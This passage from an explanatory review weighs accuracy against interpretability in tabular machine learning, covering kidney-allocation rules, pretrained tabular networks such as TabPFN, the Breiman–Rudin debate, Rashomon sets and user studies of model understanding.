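The single tree achieved about two thirds of XGBoost's improvement over the clinical score. The remaining 2.7 percentage points amount to about 580 kidneys in the test set.

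Pollack and colleagues then combined the tree with 80 rules extracted from the random forest. They set the penalty for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence at 1, and the penalty for offering an easy-to-place one out of sequence at 0.5. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for the normal sequence and 0.5p for an out-of-sequence offer. These are equal at p = 2/3. A rule recommends the normal sequence if its whole confidence interval for p lies above 2/3, and an out-of-sequence offer if the whole interval lies below 2/3. Otherwise it makes no recommendation.

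The rules settled 93.5% of cases. In the other 6.5%, the tree and the extracted rules disagreed or both abstained, and XGBoost made the prediction as a stand-in for a human expert. Except on the kidneys with the worst clinical scores, the combined system did about as well as the full random forest, which was generally slightly worse than XGBoost. Any loss relative to XGBoost alone came from the cases the rules settled, because the deferred cases got the same XGBoost predictions either way.

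The 93.5% is the share of cases in which the rules gave an answer, not the share they got right. A rule can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong about many individual kidneys. The system is also less simple than a single small tree, because 113 rules contribute to its decisions. A doctor can read the few that apply to one kidney, but reviewing all of them takes much longer. (Pollack and colleagues had a language model help with that review by comparing the rules with medical literature.)

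### Insurance pricing with embeddings

Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, tested whether learned representations beat readable columns when the predictor stays the same. They predicted the number of French car insurance claims with a Poisson regression, a linear model for the logarithm of the expected count. One version used variables hand-engineered from the driver's age, vehicle, region and claims history. For the other, they used a language model to convert a written description of the same policyholder into an embedding, then compressed it before giving it to the regression.

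The embedding did better when there were few policies to learn from. With more data, which did better depended on the language model and on how many dimensions the researchers kept. In one comparison, the engineered variables had a slightly lower error (a deviance of 0.3211, versus 0.3229 for the embedding), so using readable variables did not reduce accuracy in this case. The difference of about 0.6% would matter little to most insurers.

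The embedding won with scarce data, even though hand-engineered features should need fewer examples. This may be because the language model was pretrained on huge amounts of text, from which it could have learned, for example, that certain regions or car brands are similar. Pretraining had the same effect in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on photographs. The embedding also brought a new risk, because adding any field outside the usual template to the description changed the predictions, even if the field should have had no bearing on the price.

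### Pretrained tabular networks

Most of these comparisons leave out the strongest current black boxes, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. TabPFN, the best-known family, learns from artificial tables that its developers generate. Given a new dataset, the network takes in the labelled rows and the rows to predict, and outputs predictions without further training. This is convenient, but the model has no curves or rules to read, and the latest core version has 220 million parameters.

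In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared an early version with EBMs on 51 carefully chosen datasets. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest set at 1,000. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (the leader) | 1569 | 83% |
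| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 67% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1292 | |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 16% |

TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training rows, so the researchers filled in its scores on larger datasets, and its rating probably understates how well it does on small ones. The EBM's rating is for a weighted average of several EBMs. In regression, this average is still a GAM, because a weighted sum of additive models is also additive.

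Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much. In the benchmark, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM on average. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.85, 14.4% less error would mean an AUROC of about 0.87. The 14.4% figure somewhat overstates the accuracy lost by choosing an EBM, because nobody knows in advance which method will be best on a new dataset.

Pretrained networks have improved greatly since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUROC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Banks often want readable models for this kind of problem.

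Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version of TabPFN, which ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena. All of the top ten are pretrained networks or automated systems that combine many models. The strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 won 96% of its comparisons with the best model that wasn't a pretrained tabular network. EBMs were well behind the best such models in 2025, so TabPFN-3.5 almost certainly beats them on nearly all of these datasets. The average gap is probably wider than the 14.4% of 2025, though win rates don't measure how much wider.

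### When new data differ from the training data

TabArena draws its training and test rows at random from the same table, but a bank or hospital applies its model to later cases or to new places. Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such changes. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned and ensembled conventional neural networks did better on tables split by time or by group, such as by hospital. Many of those tables are very large, and on tables with up to 100,000 rows TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives.

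Additive models may have an advantage under some changes of this kind. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a connected region of cases from the training data and tested models on that region. Across 22 regression datasets, R² fell by an average of 0.247 less for their generalized additive model (GAM) than for LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees. It fell less for the GAM on 18 of the 22.

Two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median difference was 0.12. The researchers also chose the regions to be hard for other models, so real changes may be milder. The advantage may not extend to EBMs, because a smooth curve can follow a trend across a gap in the data, while an EBM's curve consists of steps, like the predictions of LightGBM.

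## Why do researchers disagree about a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, argued in 2001 that accurate models usually have to be complicated. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds interpretable models, thinks this is usually false for tabular data. They disagree partly about how well simple models predict and partly about which models count as simple.

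### Breiman's case for a trade-off

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) graded models on interpretability and prediction. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" and called this conflict the Occam dilemma.

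His main evidence was a comparison on ten datasets. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten.

| Dataset | Error, random forest | Error, single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Breiman also argued that people can learn more about their data from a black box than from a readable model. One of his examples used 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. With 19 variables per patient, logistic regression had an error of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%, a difference of about eight patients. To find out which variables the forest relied on, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17, which were closely correlated, stood out. In the logistic regression,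 variables 7 and 11 had stood out instead. When logistic regression used only those two, its error rose to 22.9%, higher than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives.

The same example gives some support to the other side. A forest that used only variable 12 had an error of 14.3%, and a model with one input is just a curve, which anyone can plot. Even logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19 variables. So the forest found the right variable, but a model simple enough to draw then kept about 60% of the forest's advantage. (Breiman picked the variable using all 155 patients, so these errors are probably a little too low.)

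Another argument for a trade-off is that, logically, the best model in a restricted class can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But Dziugaite and colleagues showed that when data are limited, learning from the restricted class can still produce a more accurate model. Even with unlimited data, the two best models could be equally accurate, so the argument doesn't prove that interpretability reduces accuracy.

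In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists. They contrast this situation with algorithmic fairness, where a theorem shows that two common statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible. A similar theorem for this trade-off would need a precise definition of interpretability, and nobody has one that fits every domain.

### What Rudin counts as simple

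Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that "there is necessarily a trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well when data have naturally meaningful features. Because this claim applies to data whose features are already meaningful, it concerns the choice of model rather than the choice of features.

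Rudin (2025) replies to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She thinks that by "simple" he meant linear models and trees from CART, a greedy program from 1984. Her own simple models include generalized additive models and optimised trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. The difference matters because an additive model can, for example, let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't.

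This is a fair objection to Breiman's table, which tests one way of building trees. But the table doesn't show that better trees would have matched the forest's accuracy, and on some tasks they probably couldn't have while staying small. For example, a tree that classifies letters of the alphabet needs at least one leaf for each of the 26 letters.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection in a comment published alongside Breiman's paper. Hoadley had built a scorecard that divided each of 27 customer characteristics into intervals, assigned points to each interval and added up the points. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and adding interactions between characteristics didn't improve it. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. Hoadley's scorecard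 had 162 weights, though, so it is a weak example of a simple model.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) supports her view with newer loan data from FICO. The task is to predict who will default from 23 features.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
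| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The accuracies have a standard deviation of about two points across ten test folds, so most of these models are practically tied. A single optimised tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%.

FICO released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it. Rudin and colleagues infer that interpretable models should do well on many other problems too. But they also say that the applicants seem especially difficult to predict, and under their own theory, simple models should do best on this kind of data.

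### The Rashomon argument

The theory starts from an observation Breiman made in the same 2001 paper. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations usually fit almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the best:

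loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ.

If the best model has an error of 20% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less. Rudin's argument that such a set often contains a simple model has five steps:

1. Outcomes are noisy. Two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently.
2. Noise makes a model's training score a less reliable guide to its score on new cases, so complex models overfit more easily.
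3. The analyst notices the overfitting in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class predict well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves a version of this for decision trees and finds the same pattern for trees and linear models on 19 datasets.
5. With so many good models, some are likely to be simpler still.

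Noisy outcomes also narrow the accuracy gap between models, much as scorers' errors do in sleep staging. Suppose an ideal model predicts the likelier outcome for each of 100 patients, and a simpler model predicts the less likely one for ten of them. If the likelier outcome always happens, the models get 100 and 90 patients right. If it happens only 70% of the time, they get 70 and 66 right on average, because the simpler model's ten less likely predictions are still right 30% of the time. The simpler model will also tie with or beat the ideal one in about 15% of such samples.

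The last step is a geometric argument. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

### The conditions it needs

The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple class closely approximates the complex one. In the example with 100 patients, noise alone only reduced the loss from ten points to four.

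The second condition can fail even when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a machine usually fails when an odd number of its ten switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A decision tree that uses fewer than ten switches predicts no better than guessing, and one that uses all ten needs 1,024 leaves. Real tabular datasets rarely have this structure, but researchers have to check whether theirs does.

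Rudin and colleagues think the second condition generally holds. They cite a theorem that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree can be far too large to read, so the theorem doesn't show that a small tree is nearly as accurate.

The better evidence is empirical. Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees and polynomials of increasing complexity to 52 datasets. In every case, training error fell at first and then stayed roughly level while the share of good models shrank. Extra complexity therefore stopped helping at some point, at least for those two kinds of model. The researchers also suggest running several standard methods first. If all of them score about the same, there may be many good models (a large Rashomon set), and it is worth searching for an interpretable one.

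Breiman's own results partly fit the theory. On the diabetes data, the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time and made only 4% fewer errors than the single tree. On the other nine datasets, it made 28% to 89% fewer. The glass data fit less well, since the forest's error rate was similarly high there but its lead over the tree was much larger. That error may come more from a shortage of data than from noise, because the dataset has only 214 samples in six classes.

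Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in these problems. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so there may be few models that perform about equally well to choose from. On noisy problems, she says, such networks haven't made much progress "because they can't".

That claim was too strong even for tabular data, where pretrained networks now lead the main benchmark, though often by only a modest margin over the best additive models. To test her explanation directly, researchers could sort datasets by noise and check whether the accuracy gap shrinks as noise increases. This is difficult because an outcome can look random when nobody recorded the variable that explains it.

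### Can interpretability make a model more accurate?

Rudin goes further and argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. Her main example is a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. When the team tested different algorithms on the same version of the data, their performance differed by at most 1%, and boosting did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could comment on the logistic regression model, which helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions.

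Rudin reports significant improvements from this process and says that sparse models with meaningful features were the most accurate in the end, but she gives no figures for either claim. The case is good evidence that a readable model can help people repair a dataset. It is weaker evidence for using that model to make the final predictions, because a black-box model can also be trained on the repaired data.

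The best-known medical case dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, but hospitals had caused it by sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors had relied on a model with this pattern to send those patients home, some of them could have died.

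A neural network had the best AUROC, 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered it too dangerous to use because it had probably learned the asthma pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried, and a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it.

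Removing that effect would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because patients with asthma in the held-out data had received the same intensive care and so also survived more often. The pneumonia case shows that a model can be accurate on recorded data and still give dangerous advice. It also gives evidence for both sides of the debate about the trade-off. The researchers in the 1990s gave up 0.09 of AUROC for a model they could check, but the 2015 model made that sacrifice look unnecessary.

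Rudin also points out that simple models give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance of re-arrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin says a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, is equally accurate. With three inputs, only about 3% of forms would contain an error. However, a single error could easily reverse the three-rule list's prediction, but may barely change a COMPAS score.

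### Do people understand simpler models better?

Both sides usually assume that people understand a short tree or a linear formula better than a random forest. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted which students would fail or which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict the model's output for a new case and name the feature that most affected its predictions overall.

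Participants did about equally well with interpretable models and black boxes on both tasks, with no statistically significant difference. They also found the interpretable models more confusing. Many assumed that the feature at the top of the decision tree or at the end of a branch was the most important, even though the instructions listed the features' actual importance.

The study shows that a readable model doesn't automatically help people who have only a few minutes to look at it, but not that the two kinds of model are equally understandable in general. Everyone received a summary of which features mattered most, so participants could name the top one without understanding how the model worked. Bell and colleagues also found that the wording of this task confused some people.

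Grote and Buchholz doubt that short experiments of this kind predict what happens in real jobs, where people have more at stake and get used to a model over time. They describe two other studies with discouraging results. In one, people could follow a simple model's predictions better but didn't make better decisions or correct its mistakes. In the other, people with interpretable models became overconfident even when the output was obviously wrong.

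Bell and colleagues' accuracy results depend on the measure. The best interpretable model and the best black box were within about one percentage point of each other in both tasks. But if tax officials could inspect only the quarter of houses with the highest scores, 85% of the best black box's selections would be correct, compared with 78% of the best interpretable model's. On the student data, the two tied on this measure.

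As the child-welfare screeners found, a readable model can still depend on obscure features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate how hard features were to understand, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), in two datasets, one about phone customers who leave and one about the bodily signs of smoking. The hardest features included some with plain names, such as "Partner" (2.88) and "hearing (left)" (3.38). Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people knew the words but not the scale used to measure the features.

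They then compared two ways of choosing five features for a model. One used the five most predictive features, and the other used the five easiest to understand from the ten most predictive. Choosing the easier ones changed balanced accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points across two datasets and two kinds of model. Any loss in accuracy was therefore small, but the features were also only slightly clearer, with average ratings about 0.3 points higher. Each feature had only about 14 ratings, and nobody tested whether the resulting explanations were easier to follow.

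### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how much accuracy the best small model loses on a given kind of data, whether noise explains the size of the loss, and whether doctors or officials understand a model better after months of using it.

Other disagreements come from different uses of the word "interpretable". Rudin uses it to describe a model's form, while Bell and colleagues measure what people can do with a model. A seven-leaf tree can therefore be interpretable in Rudin's sense and still confuse the people who use it.

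"Interpretable" takes on yet another meaning for images. Some deep networks classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical parts learned in training. Grote and Buchholz report that one such network came close to the best accuracy on mammograms. They note that it is still a deep network, so calling it interpretable means no longer tying interpretability to simplicity. It counts as interpretable because it has to follow steps somewhat like a doctor's reasoning. Someone who requires that a person be able to follow the model's whole calculation would still see a large trade-off on images.

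Researchers can also agree on the numbers and definitions but disagree about how large a loss of accuracy matters. On Breiman's diabetes data, the forest's 1.1-point lead counts as a win for the more complex model, but if θ is two points, the tree and the forest could belong to the same Rashomon set. For predictions about donated kidneys, even a gap of a few points may be too large to accept.

Grote and Buchholz argue that some of these choices are easy. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers can check its predictions by experiment. Since accurate prediction matters more than understanding for now, they see no real trade-off there. But researchers who choose the opaque model still give up an explanation of how proteins fold, even if nearly everyone agrees the accuracy is worth it.
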